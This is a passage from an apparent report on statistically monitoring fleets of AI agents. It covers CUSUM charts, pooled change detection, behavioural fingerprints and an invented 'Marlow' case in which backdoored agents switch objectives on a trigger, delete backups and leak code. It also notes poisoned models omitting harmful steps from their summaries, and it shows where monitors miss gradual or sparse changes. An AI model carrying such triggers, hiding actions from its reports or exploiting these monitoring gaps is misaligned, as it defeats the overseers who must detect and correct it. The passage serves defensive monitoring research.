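The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate test, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had redirected an old Mistral model to a different one. The other seven remain unconfirmed, though two may be related to another Together AI notice.

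### Fingerprints and evidence that builds up

Border inputs are specific to a model, so an auditor may need to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every model. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests, and the replies together form a fingerprint. The system turns the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the spread of these numbers with a baseline.

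An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every hour on an unchanged model, would raise an average of 1.2 false alarms a day. Stability Monitor instead uses e-values, which measure the accumulated evidence for a change. If nothing has changed, an e-value averages no more than 1, so it can reach 100 in at most 1% of cases. With the right method of accumulation, this 1% limit holds however often someone checks the e-value.

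In controlled tests, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy of the same model at the next fingerprint. Detecting a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests over 18 hours. Combining results across fingerprints let the system detect a difference too small for one comparison to establish, but an attacker could do a lot of damage in that time.

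In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. This change is better confirmed than most of the suspected ones, but it also shows that a correct alarm can have a harmless cause. At another provider, almost every fingerprint counted as a change, so an alarm there would mean very little.

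A company that buys model access through a reseller may want to check that it is getting the right model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, did this by asking five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. Models asked for a random number, for instance, differ in which numbers they pick most often, so the pattern of answers helps to identify them. On four of the 16 current models in the study, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and a check cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The test sometimes rejected the right model when only its settings had changed, and it can't distinguish a change of settings from a change of model.

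All these methods also assume that the provider treats test questions like any others. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger alternative, where secure hardware signs each response together with a record of the exact model and settings. This would need the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that does not yet exist for AI services at commercial scale.

### When only the memory has changed

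A simple comparison of Marlow's shared memory with yesterday's copy would show hundreds of differences, even if the model and software hadn't changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that normal version control doesn't prompt anyone to retest an agent when only its memory has changed, even though the notes stored there may have changed what it does.

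One proposed method uses a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with its original model, settings and memory. The operator regularly gives the twin a sample of the live agent's inputs and compares their behavior. Another method is to change selected notes in the agent's memory while keeping everything else fixed, which can show whether a particular note is responsible for the change. For either comparison, the harness needs to replay recorded tool results so that a change in a web page isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

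A twin from January would also help Marlow work out when the rule arrived. If the twin ignored the August incident report in an isolated test, the live agents probably acquired the rule later, through memory or an update. If it switched, the rule was probably there in January, provided that clean agents did not switch too. One run would not settle the matter, because about 21% of the live agents that read the report did not switch. If an implanted twin had the same chance of staying normal each time, it would do so in three independent runs with a probability of:

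$$
0.21^3 \approx 1\%
$$

The twin's clock would also have to say August, in case the trigger included a date.

### What to record about an agent's actions

When an unchanged agent meets its trigger, its actions are the main evidence. Its written summary is less reliable, since the poisoned models in *SilentCall* left the harmful step out of theirs. Four kinds of record would have been especially useful at Marlow:

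| Record | What the switched agents would have shown |
|---|---|
| Tools and commands, in order | Deletion commands that build agents hardly ever use |
| Destinations | An outside address that was not in the baseline |
| Data volume | Large uploads soon after reading private code |
| Permissions requested | Attempts to reach backups unrelated to the task |

Some of these signs can be recognised without statistics. A build agent that tries to delete a backup for the first time deserves an immediate check, whatever its average behaviour. Data volume is harder to judge because a normal release may involve a large upload.

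To judge a sudden change in an agent, Marlow needs to know how much the agent varies when nothing is wrong. Two runs of the same task can differ even under identical settings. If an agent opens a different file at the second step, everything it does afterwards may also differ. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend running the same task many times with the model, settings, tools and starting memory all fixed. If 20 such runs used between 12 and 31 tool calls, a later run with 28 calls would be no reason for concern.

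This variation can be large enough to hide real effects. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. Repeated tests cover only the tasks someone chose to repeat, so Marlow would also need records from ordinary work and a baseline that it updates as the work changes.

### Page's CUSUM

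A simple alarm goes off when an observation crosses a fixed limit, often three standard deviations from the average. Because it checks each observation separately, it can miss a small change that lasts for weeks. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations.

The first step is to express each observation *x<sub>i</sub>* as a number of standard deviations *σ* from the normal average *μ*:

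$$
y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}
$$

CUSUM then keeps two running totals that start at zero, one for increases and one for decreases:

$$
C_i^{+} = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{i-1}^{+} + y_i - k\bigr), \qquad
C_i^{-} = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{i-1}^{-} - y_i - k\bigr)
$$

The alarm goes off when either total exceeds the threshold *h*. Subtracting a small allowance *k* each time pulls both totals back towards zero while behaviour is normal. Operators usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect, so 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

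Suppose that a Marlow agent normally contacts outside addresses 20 times a day, with a standard deviation of 4. It then starts to leak code in small pieces, and its average rises to 24. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, ten invented days might look like this:

| Day | Contacts | *y* − *k* | Running total *C*<sup>+</sup> |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
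| 4 | 23 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.00 | 3.25 |
| 7 | 21 | −0.25 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 26 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 24 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, although no single day came close to the simple limit of 32 contacts. Ten days is about what one would expect, because after a shift of one standard deviation the total grows by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day, and it has to reach 5.

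The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for these settings, in numbers of observations:

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Simple limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the simple limit does, but it is slightly slower for very large ones. Marlow should use both, since the agents that suddenly began deleting backups would have crossed a simple limit almost at once.

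CUSUM can also help investigators estimate when a change began. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) suggests using the first observation after the running total was last at zero as the starting point. In the example that is day 1, so the staff would look at what the agent read that morning. The estimate is rough because an ordinary busy day can lift the total shortly before the real change.

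After a clean-up, Marlow could restart both totals at 2.5 instead of zero. If the agent's behaviour were still one standard deviation off, the alarm would go off after an average of about 6 observations instead of 10. False alarms would become slightly more common, at one every 430 observations.

### Speed against false alarms

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of observations between false alarms when there is only one running total:

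$$
\text{interval} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}
$$

With two totals, the interval is half as long. To estimate the detection time, one replaces *k* with *k* minus the size of the shift. For *k* = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives:

| Threshold *h* | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect the shift |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
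| 5 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1,287 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 9,556 | 16.3 |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by only two observations and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. That is well worth the delay when the damage is slow, but not if the agent can delete the backups in its first two triggered tasks.

The figures assume that observations are independent and follow a bell curve, but neither may be true of an agent's records. Every day in the week of a big software release may be unusually busy, for example. In Bourazas's example with a single running total, a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations cut the false-alarm interval from 200 to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the ones before it and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. Counts of rare events, such as permission requests, require a different version of the formula.

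Marlow also has to decide what counts as one observation. With daily totals, each agent would produce a false alarm about every 465 working days, or nearly two years, but a small shift would take two working weeks to detect. Each agent completes about 25 tasks a day, so with one observation per task, the same settings would detect the shift in under half a day. However, each agent would then produce a false alarm about every 19 working days, or about 11 a day across Marlow's 200 agents.

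## What does watching the whole population add?

A separate monitor for every agent stops being practical in a large fleet. The CUSUM chart in the last section gives one false alarm every 465 observations on average, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. With one observation per agent per day, 100,000 agents would produce

$$
\frac{100{,}000}{465} \approx 215
$$

false alarms a day when nothing was wrong.

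Staff could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but detection would be slower. To get down to one false alarm a day across the fleet, each chart would have to average 100,000 days between false alarms. By Siegmund's approximation, that requires a threshold of about 10.4 instead of 5, which raises the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10 days to 21. Getting down to one false alarm a year would require a threshold of about 16, and detection would take an average of 33 days.

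That may be acceptable for a large change, which crosses even a high threshold quickly. The bigger weakness is that each chart uses only one agent's record. If 1,000 agents all become slightly unusual on the same morning, their charts may all stay below the threshold, even though so many small changes at once are very unlikely to be chance.

### Adding up a fleet of 10,000 agents

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 10,000 agents, and each contacts a new outside address (one that is not in its baseline) 0.1 times a day on average. The fleet then makes about 1,000 such contacts a day. If the contacts happen independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the daily total is the square root of its average:

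$$
\sqrt{1000} \approx 32
$$

One day 100 agents switch, and each averages 2 new addresses a day, up from 0.1. The total rises by 100 × (2 − 0.1) = 190, or six standard deviations, and the staff can see the rise the same day.

If only 10 agents switch, the total rises by 19, or 0.6 of a standard deviation. More than a quarter of normal days are at least that far above average. About 50 agents would have to switch for the average increase to reach the usual limit of three standard deviations.

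The ten agents are easier to find in other ways. If they all contact the same new address, they will probably stand out, because unrelated agents doing unrelated work seldom discover the same unfamiliar address on the same day. COMPA used much the same idea when it grouped similar messages. Another way is to count the agents that made several new contacts in one day:

| New addresses in one day | Agents expected in a normal fleet of 10,000 | Expected among 10 switched agents | Expected among 100 switched agents |
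|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 or more | 952 | 8.6 | 86 |
| 2 or more | 47 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 3 or more | 1.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 4 or more | 0.04 | 1.4 | 14 |

An alarm for any agent with four or more new addresses would have a 79% chance of catching at least one of the ten on the first day, and would give a false alarm about once in 26 days. The daily total uses the same data, but the signal is hard to see in it because it gives equal weight to the 9,990 agents that contributed only noise.

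### When nobody knows how many agents have changed

A total across all the agents works well for detecting a change in many of them, while a search for extreme individuals works well when only a few change. The staff don't know in advance which kind of change they will face.

This is the problem that Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, set out to solve. They considered many parallel streams of measurements, of which an unknown subset shifts upwards at an unknown time. For each stream *n*, they added up the observations since the suspected change and divided by the square root of their number. This gives a score *U<sub>n</sub>*, which is a number of standard deviations, and they set negative scores to zero. They then combined the scores of all *N* streams:

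$$
\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{U_n^2/2}\right)
$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is a guess at the share of streams that have changed. If it is 1, the formula reduces to a sum of *U<sub>n</sub>*²/2, in which a stream at 4 standard deviations counts 16 times as much as a stream at 1. If it is 0.1, the ratio rises to about 90. Streams that look normal then add almost nothing to the total, so their noise no longer hides the few that have changed. The method repeats the calculation for each possible starting time and keeps the largest result.

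Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams with a shift of one standard deviation, setting every method to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 observations. When one stream changed, the plain sum detected it after an average of 52.3 observations, the mixture formula with *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 after 31.6, and a method that used only the most extreme stream after 25.5. When 30 streams changed, the order reversed, with averages of 3.0 for the plain sum, 3.5 for the mixture and 9.6 for the most extreme stream. The mixture was never far from the best, and the guess at *p*<sub>0</sub> did not have to be very accurate. To cover a wider range, one can run two versions side by side, one for changes in few streams and one for changes in many.

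The formula assumes that every affected stream changes at the same moment. That would suit a date trigger, but agents that react to ordinary words in their work might switch over days or weeks. An older method by Yajun Mei allows for different starting times by adding up the streams' separate CUSUM totals. It was slower in these simulations, where all the changes were simultaneous, but Xie and Siegmund point out that it could be useful when streams change at different times.

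### Finding a few weak signals

It is harder to detect a small group of agents that have each changed only slightly, because no single agent stands out and the fleet total hardly moves. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) presents a test for this kind of problem, based on an idea from the statistician John Tukey.

Tukey taught it with a story. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The number of significant results means little until one compares it with the number that chance would give. Donoho and Jin made this comparison at many levels of significance and kept the most striking result:

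$$
\text{HC} = \max_{0 < \alpha \le \alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bigl(F(\alpha) - \alpha\bigr)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}
$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of tests and *F*(*α*) is the share of them that are significant at level *α*.

With 10,000 agents again and one test for each, 500 should look unusual at the 5% level by chance. If 540 do, the excess is 1.8 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. But if the same 40 extra agents also look unusual at the 1% level, where chance would give 100, the total there is 140 and the excess is 4.0 standard deviations. Because the formula takes the largest result across many levels, the alarm limit has to be somewhat higher than it would be for one level chosen in advance.

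Donoho and Jin proved that, as the number of tests grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever the ideal test would, even though the ideal test must be told how many cases have changed and by how much. For 10,000 agents, their theory puts the dividing lines between methods at 100 changed agents (the square root of 10,000) and 10 (the fourth root). Well above 100, a total across all agents can work. Between 10 and 100, higher criticism has an advantage over looking for the most extreme agent. Below 10, looking for the most extreme agent in theory works as well as any other method.

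In the middle range, higher criticism has a modest advantage over testing only the most extreme agent. With about 32 changed agents, the smallest detectable shift is, in theory, 1.5 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.7 for the most extreme agent. With 10 changed agents, it is about 2.1 for both. These results are for very large populations, so they are only rough guides for any real fleet.

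Donoho and Jin worked with a single round of tests. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, applied the method to data that keep arriving. They ran a CUSUM on each stream, worked out how unusual its current total was, and combined the results by higher criticism at every step. Their simulations with 10,000 streams gave these average detection times, in steps:

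| Streams that changed | Sum over all streams | Most extreme stream | Higher criticism | Xie and Siegmund's mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | not detected | 25.8 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
| 10 | almost never detected | 12.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 263.4 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

With 10 changed streams, the sum took an average of 998 steps in simulations that ended after 1,000, so it almost always failed to detect the change in time. The other three methods differ much less from one another. Higher criticism is only slightly faster than using the most extreme stream when few streams change, and the mixture is faster when 100 or more change. Avoiding a plain sum therefore matters more than choosing the best of the other three.

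Higher criticism also produces a list of streams to examine, because the level at which the excess is largest separates them from the rest. Many pooled alarms don't produce such a list. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes a rule that can raise an alarm before any single stream has crossed its own threshold, but the alarm establishes only that some stream has changed. A company with 10,000 agents would know that it had a problem but not which agents to isolate.

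### Averaging or multiplying the evidence

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies the same choice for audits of machine learning systems. Its method gives each stream a running score, like the e-values that Stability Monitor uses for rented models. The score starts at 1 and grows if something is wrong.

An auditor with 100 such scores can combine them in several ways. For a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the combined score has to reach 100. Two invented cases show how much the choice matters:

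| Way of combining | Every score is 1.1 | One score is 10,000, the rest are 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest score, divided by 100 | 0.011 | 100 |
| Average | 1.1 | 101 |
| Product | 13,781 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the scores combines weak evidence from 100 streams into very strong evidence, but it also lets 99 uneventful streams cancel out one that has clearly gone wrong. The average and the largest score are better at detecting that one stream but worse at combining weak evidence. The usual method uses the largest score. Its guaranteed upper limit on the average detection time rises slowly as streams are added, even if all the added streams are faulty, though the actual detection time may be shorter. Bharti and colleagues proved a better guarantee for a balanced test that uses both averaging and multiplying. Its upper limit falls roughly in proportion to the number of streams when many are faulty,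 and grows no faster than the usual method's when only a few are.

A fleet operator would probably want a balanced test, because an implant in a shared model could switch most of the fleet, while a poisoned note in one team's memory might affect only a handful of agents. The choice of test would have made little difference at Marlow, where 110 of 200 agents switched on one day and almost any count of the agents' actions would have shown the change.

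### What if the agents are not independent?

Nearly all of these calculations, including those of Xie and Siegmund and of Donoho and Jin, assume that agents behave independently of one another on the same day. That assumption is usually wrong because agents in a fleet share models, software and news, and even quite small violations of it matter.

For *n* agents whose daily counts each have variance *σ*², and in which every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the total is:

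$$
n\sigma^2\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)
$$

In the fleet of 10,000 agents, *σ*² is 0.1. The change in the total when 100 agents switch is always 190, but its significance depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between any two agents | Standard deviation of the daily total | An increase of 190, in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 105 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 318 | 0.6 |

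A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice by comparing two agents, but it hides the 100 switched agents completely. If the staff keep using a standard deviation of 32, they will instead get false alarms on most days. An operator should estimate the normal variation of the total from past daily totals, not from a formula that assumes independence. Gong and colleagues note that higher criticism tolerates mild dependence. Bharti and colleagues' averaging rule is also much safer than their multiplication rule when streams are related, because multiplying counts the same surprise once for every agent that shared it.

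A new release can suddenly break the assumption. If version 2 of a coding agent downloads its documentation from a new server, all 10,000 agents will contact the same unfamiliar address within a day or so of the update. A news event can do the same without any change to the agents. After someone announces a serious flaw in a popular software library, thousands of agents may read the same security notice and start changing the same files. Either event would set off the alarm for a shared new address, which was useful for finding ten switched agents.

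### Staggered updates and comparison groups

Software companies often install an update on a small share of machines first to limit the damage from a bad release. A staggered update also provides a comparison group, because agents with the old version are exposed to the same news and working day as agents with the new one.

Suppose the company picks 1,000 of its 10,000 agents at random and updates them on Monday. On Wednesday the news of a software flaw breaks, and the average number of new addresses per agent changes as follows:

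| Group | Last week | Wednesday |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 updated agents | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 9,000 agents not yet updated | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The fleet total has risen from 1,000 to 2,510, an increase of nearly 48 times the original standard deviation. But the updated group differs from the other group by only 0.01, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.017. The update is therefore an unlikely cause, and the staff can look for something that affected everyone. If the updated group had risen to 0.50 while the other stayed at 0.25, the staff would have good reason to stop the rollout.

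The agents in the two groups have to be comparable, so Marlow would need to split its agents at random within each job. It could not update its build servers first and use the laptops as the comparison, because build-server and laptop agents do different work. Its cloud accounts have only 20 agents, so each group there would have 10, and the comparison would reveal only large differences.

A rollout without incident is poor evidence that a release contains no implant, because perhaps nobody has sent the trigger yet. Keeping a few agents on the old version for longer is more informative. If an incident report then reaches both groups and only the updated agents switch objectives, the staff learn within hours that the cause came with the update. If both groups switch, the cause is probably something they have in common, such as the report itself or a note in their shared memory. To tell these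 apart, the company would need another group with a separate memory. Agents held back also miss security fixes, so a company should not hold any back when the update closes a dangerous security hole.

### Using questions as a comparison group

Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, made a different comparison, between subjects that an outside event should affect and subjects that it should not. They built 99 simulated members of the US Congress, all using the same language model but each drawing on a database of one real politician's tweets. They questioned the agents twice a year from 2018 to 2024, each time giving them access only to tweets written up to that date.

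The agents answered 100 questions about public health, 100 about politics in general and 100 about sweets and chocolate, 25 times each. For a single subject on a single date, that makes 247,500 answers. The method for comparing them has three steps:

1. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers average the 25 lists for each question.
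2. They measure the distance between every pair of agents, at every pair of dates, from the differences between these averages.
3. They place all the agents on one map so that the distances between points match the measured distances as well as possible, much as one could redraw a map of a country from a table of the distances between its towns.

In this shared behavioural space, agents that give similar answers are close together, and an agent moves when its answers change. Because the same map covers all the dates, the researchers can also tell whether the agents moved together.

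The largest changes on public health came in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The correlation between the size of a change and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51 for public health, 0.34 for general politics and 0.01 for sweets. The correlation for general politics could be due to chance.

The tests detected some change in the agents on all three subjects, so a monitor that reported only whether anything had changed would have raised an alarm at almost every date. The control questions, about sweets, were important because they showed how much change was routine. The pandemic stood out only in comparison with that routine change.

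The experiment also illustrates how a single outside event can move a large population of agents at once, with no attacker and no fault in any of them. The map doesn't identify the cause of a movement. Here the researchers could narrow down the cause because only the tweets changed and the model stayed the same. In a real fleet, the model, the memory and the extensions might all change in the same week.

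This evidence comes from only one event and one simulated system, with 14 dates. In simulations, the test for individual agents wrongly reported a change in 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, against a target of 5%. In a fleet of 10,000 unchanged agents, that would be 500 to 1,000 false alarms at every check. A test for whole groups, such as all the members of one party, stayed close to the 5% target in most settings and took far less computing time.

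### A control chart for a whole population

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this map into a continuous monitor and tested it on a simulated sleeper. They first place the agents in the shared behavioural space. They then make a second map, on which each point represents the entire population at one time, and times when the population behaved similarly are close together. In their experiments, the second map had a single dimension, so the state of the whole system at time *t* was one number, *φ<sub>t</sub>*. The alarm goes off when this number is too far from its recent average:

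$$
|\varphi_t - \hat\mu_t| > k\,\hat\sigma_t
$$

Here *μ̂<sub>t</sub>* and *σ̂<sub>t</sub>* are the average and standard deviation of *φ* over a reference period, and *k* is usually 2 or 3.

In the main experiment, five agents running GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, shared a pool of 50 questions. The answers to 40 never changed, while the answers to the other 10 changed from time to time, like the price of a share. Each agent started with only some of the answers and learned the rest by asking the other agents, so a healthy agent had to keep updating its memory.

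One of the five agents was a sleeper that behaved normally for 400 steps, then began to answer other agents' questions with a planted phrase. In the abrupt version, the probability that it did this rose to 75% within 10 steps. The chart showed the change clearly, with several readings in a row outside the three-standard-deviation limits. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply at the same time and later partly recovered.

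This demonstration is useful, but the case was fairly easy. One agent in five was a sleeper, compared with 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 in the example of new addresses. The other agents also saved the planted phrase and repeated it about 80% of the times they retrieved it, so the chart showed the phrase spreading as well as the sleepers switching. Finally, the phrase came up in answer to any question, whereas standard questions would not have revealed the switch at Marlow. Detecting that switch would have required a map of what the agents did, built from their commands and destinations.

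### Fixed and moving baselines

Helm and colleagues compared a fixed baseline, taken from steps 100 to 300, with a moving baseline, taken from the previous 200 steps. As the agents learned, the population drifted away from its early behaviour, so the chart with the fixed baseline raised repeated alarms although no agent was hostile. The moving baseline followed the drift and avoided most of these false alarms, but it can miss a change that is gradual enough to become part of the baseline as it happens.

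The researchers describe a trade-off between learning and security. A chart with a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning as a fault, while one with a moving baseline misses some changes that it should flag. They conjecture that no monitor can fully avoid this trade-off, but they have proved it only for these two kinds of chart. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends pooled detection to gradual change in some of the streams, but it assumes that the normal level is known and constant. That assumption is reasonable for a machine part that slowly wears out, but much less so for agents that learn.

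An operator can use both a moving and a fixed baseline. Marlow could use a moving baseline for daily alarms and compare the fleet with January's behaviour once a month. The monthly comparison would nearly always show differences, so a person would have to decide whether the new work explained them.

A moving baseline also makes alarms short-lived. After an abrupt and lasting switch, the new behaviour gradually fills the 200-step reference period, and the chart then raises no more alarms than it did before the switch. Alarms from a large jump can stop sooner, because the new readings also widen the limits. A jump of six standard deviations would, on average, fall back inside limits of three standard deviations after about 15 steps. Someone who checked the chart later might see nothing wrong. The harness should therefore record every alarm and stop updating the baseline after an alarm until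 somebody has explained it.

### From five agents to 100,000

Calling a language model for every answer was too expensive for large experiments, so Helm and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that looked up a stored answer or repeated the planted phrase. In a small system, the rule produced results similar to the real model's. They then simulated populations of 100 to 100,000 agents, with up to 100 sleepers.

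How far the planted phrase spread depended mainly on the share of sleepers and on how many others each agent could talk to. With 10 sleepers, a pool of 500 questions and about nine contacts per agent, the phrase reached all the other agents in a population of 100 but only 1% of them in a population of 100,000. With about 1,000 contacts per agent, the figure for the largest population was 8%. Multiplying both the number of sleepers and the population by ten gave almost the same result. Size therefore gives a large fleet some protection only if the number of sleepers doesn't grow with the fleet, but it would grow if the implant came with a shared model.

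These larger runs tested only gradual changes, so they provide no evidence on how well the chart would detect an abrupt switch in 100,000 agents. They also monitored a panel of 100 agents instead of the whole population, and the researchers made sure that the panel contained a sleeper. A random panel would often have missed them. With 100 sleepers among 100,000 agents, the chance that a random panel of 100 includes at least one is:

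$$
1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 10\%
$$

The other 90% of the time, the panel could show the switch only through its effect on the honest agents. An implant that makes each agent act alone may have no such effect. Asking the standard questions takes enough resources that sampling makes sense, but a harness already records each agent's actions, and counting those across the entire fleet takes comparatively few resources.

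The published chart has another limit for live use, because the researchers drew the maps after the experiment ended, using data from all times, including after the switch. A live monitor would have to fix its map using data from an early period, then place new readings on it. If a sleeper were already active in that period, its behavior would help define what counts as normal. The chart also covers the population as a whole and doesn't identify the agent responsible.

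### How much has anyone tested on real fleets?

Watching the whole population adds very little. The statistical theory of pooled detection is well developed, but Xie and Siegmund tested it on simulated numbers that follow a bell curve, as did Gong and colleagues. The behavioural maps come from 99 simulated politicians and from small groups of agents that exchange stored answers. None of these experiments used a fleet of deployed agents with tools or included an implant that a realistic trigger switched on.

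In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run and repair systems of agents, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) call research on the subject sparse and warn that methods for finding anomalies in ordinary software logs don't carry over directly. A server that fails usually leaves an error message, but an agent can make a bad plan and carry out every step without an error. The logs of a fleet whose agents had switched objectives might likewise be full of successful commands.

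In one of the few tests on a complete agent system, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, monitored an early-stage system for checking accounting documents across 220 runs. They planted known errors in some of the documents and compared each run with the average of the others, so that a very odd run would not pull the average towards itself. The monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together caused so much disturbance.

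The documents were synthetic and the planted errors were accounting mistakes, so this did not test whether monitoring can detect a switch. The monitoring found the faulty connections and sorted its findings by severity, sending 243 to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, which would make a large number of alarms easier to manage. But the result suggests a company has to get its agents working consistently before it can expect to notice subtle changes in them. Marlow's six quiet months would help with that. A fleet reconfigured every week may never have a stable baseline, and if hundreds of owners share a fleet, perhaps nobody has all the records needed to calculate one.

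## Who can watch a fleet, and what can they do when it changes?

Several parties usually hold parts of the record that a fleet's baseline needs, and none of them sees the whole fleet at work:

| Party | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies for all its customers, including the tool calls its model proposes | What the harness does with those calls, and anything customers choose not to log |
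| Harness or platform operator | Patterns across all its clients, if the agents run on its service | Agents whose owners run the software themselves |
| Organisation running the agents | Its own agents' commands, files, memory and credentials | Other fleets, and the provider's internal records |
| Network operator | Destinations, times and data volumes | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, published extensions, code repositories and incident reports | Nearly everything inside a company |

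On the Tuesday in August, Marlow's model provider could have seen 110 agents propose similar deletion commands, but it would not have known whether Marlow had ordered a clean-up. Marlow knew it hadn't ordered one, but couldn't tell whether the same thing was happening at other companies.

How much a provider can see also depends on its customers' choices. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that some providers let business customers turn off input and output logging and have stored records deleted. This protects trade secrets, but the provider can't look back to find when a change began.

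Some companies buy an agent as part of a commercial product, and the same agent may serve hundreds of other clients. Each client gets a filtered report on its own activity, and only the vendor can compare activity across clients. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the vendor has no obligation to tell clients about patterns it finds. If the vendor's own update introduced the hidden rule, the vendor would be both the source of the switch and the party best placed to notice it.

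### Agents that no provider sees

When an organisation downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware, no provider receives the requests or issues a bill that would reveal a sudden rise in use. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that outsiders can see almost no trace of this use. A public hub can count a model's downloads, but it can't recall the copies or detect where they are running.

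One specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* estimated that a model near the frontier needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors. That rules out most home computers, but a company can buy or rent that much hardware. Several interviewees expected capable agents to keep relying on a few large cloud providers, where someone could monitor them. That expectation is least likely to hold for agents run by a well-funded organisation with a reason to avoid monitoring.

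The owner can still see much of what an agent does, because the operating system can log the files it opens and the programs it starts, and the agent can't easily alter that log. Outsiders may have to rely on complaints from people who dealt with the agent, and those people would need to realise that something was wrong and know where to report it.

### A pattern split between companies

Suppose the invented fleet of 10,000 agents from the last section is split between 50 unrelated companies, with 200 agents each. Each company then expects its agents to contact 20 new outside addresses a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. One morning, two agents in every company switch and contact the same unfamiliar address. Each company's total rises by two, less than half a standard deviation. But anyone who could see all 50 companies' records would find 100 agents contacting one address.

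An organisation can see its own agents but not a wider pattern they may be part of, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls a population-scale monitoring gap. The gap is easier to close when agents share a marketplace, because the companies using it can agree to report incidents to each other and its operator can record which agents deal with which. On the open internet, agents from different owners interact through websites, tool servers and messages that no single operator controls, so nobody has the records needed to monitor the population or the authority to demand them.

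Even counting the agents is difficult. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but nobody issues them to self-hosted agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. If a thousand accounts there act alike, they might be independent agents or one person's experiment.

Records can also be incomplete inside one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show each agent's tools separately, so nobody sees the whole sequence when one agent's actions set off another's. The paper also scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and finds five threats that no framework addresses. A language model drafted the list of threats and one specialist did the initial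 review, so the scores are only a rough guide to what the frameworks lack.

### What can outsiders detect?

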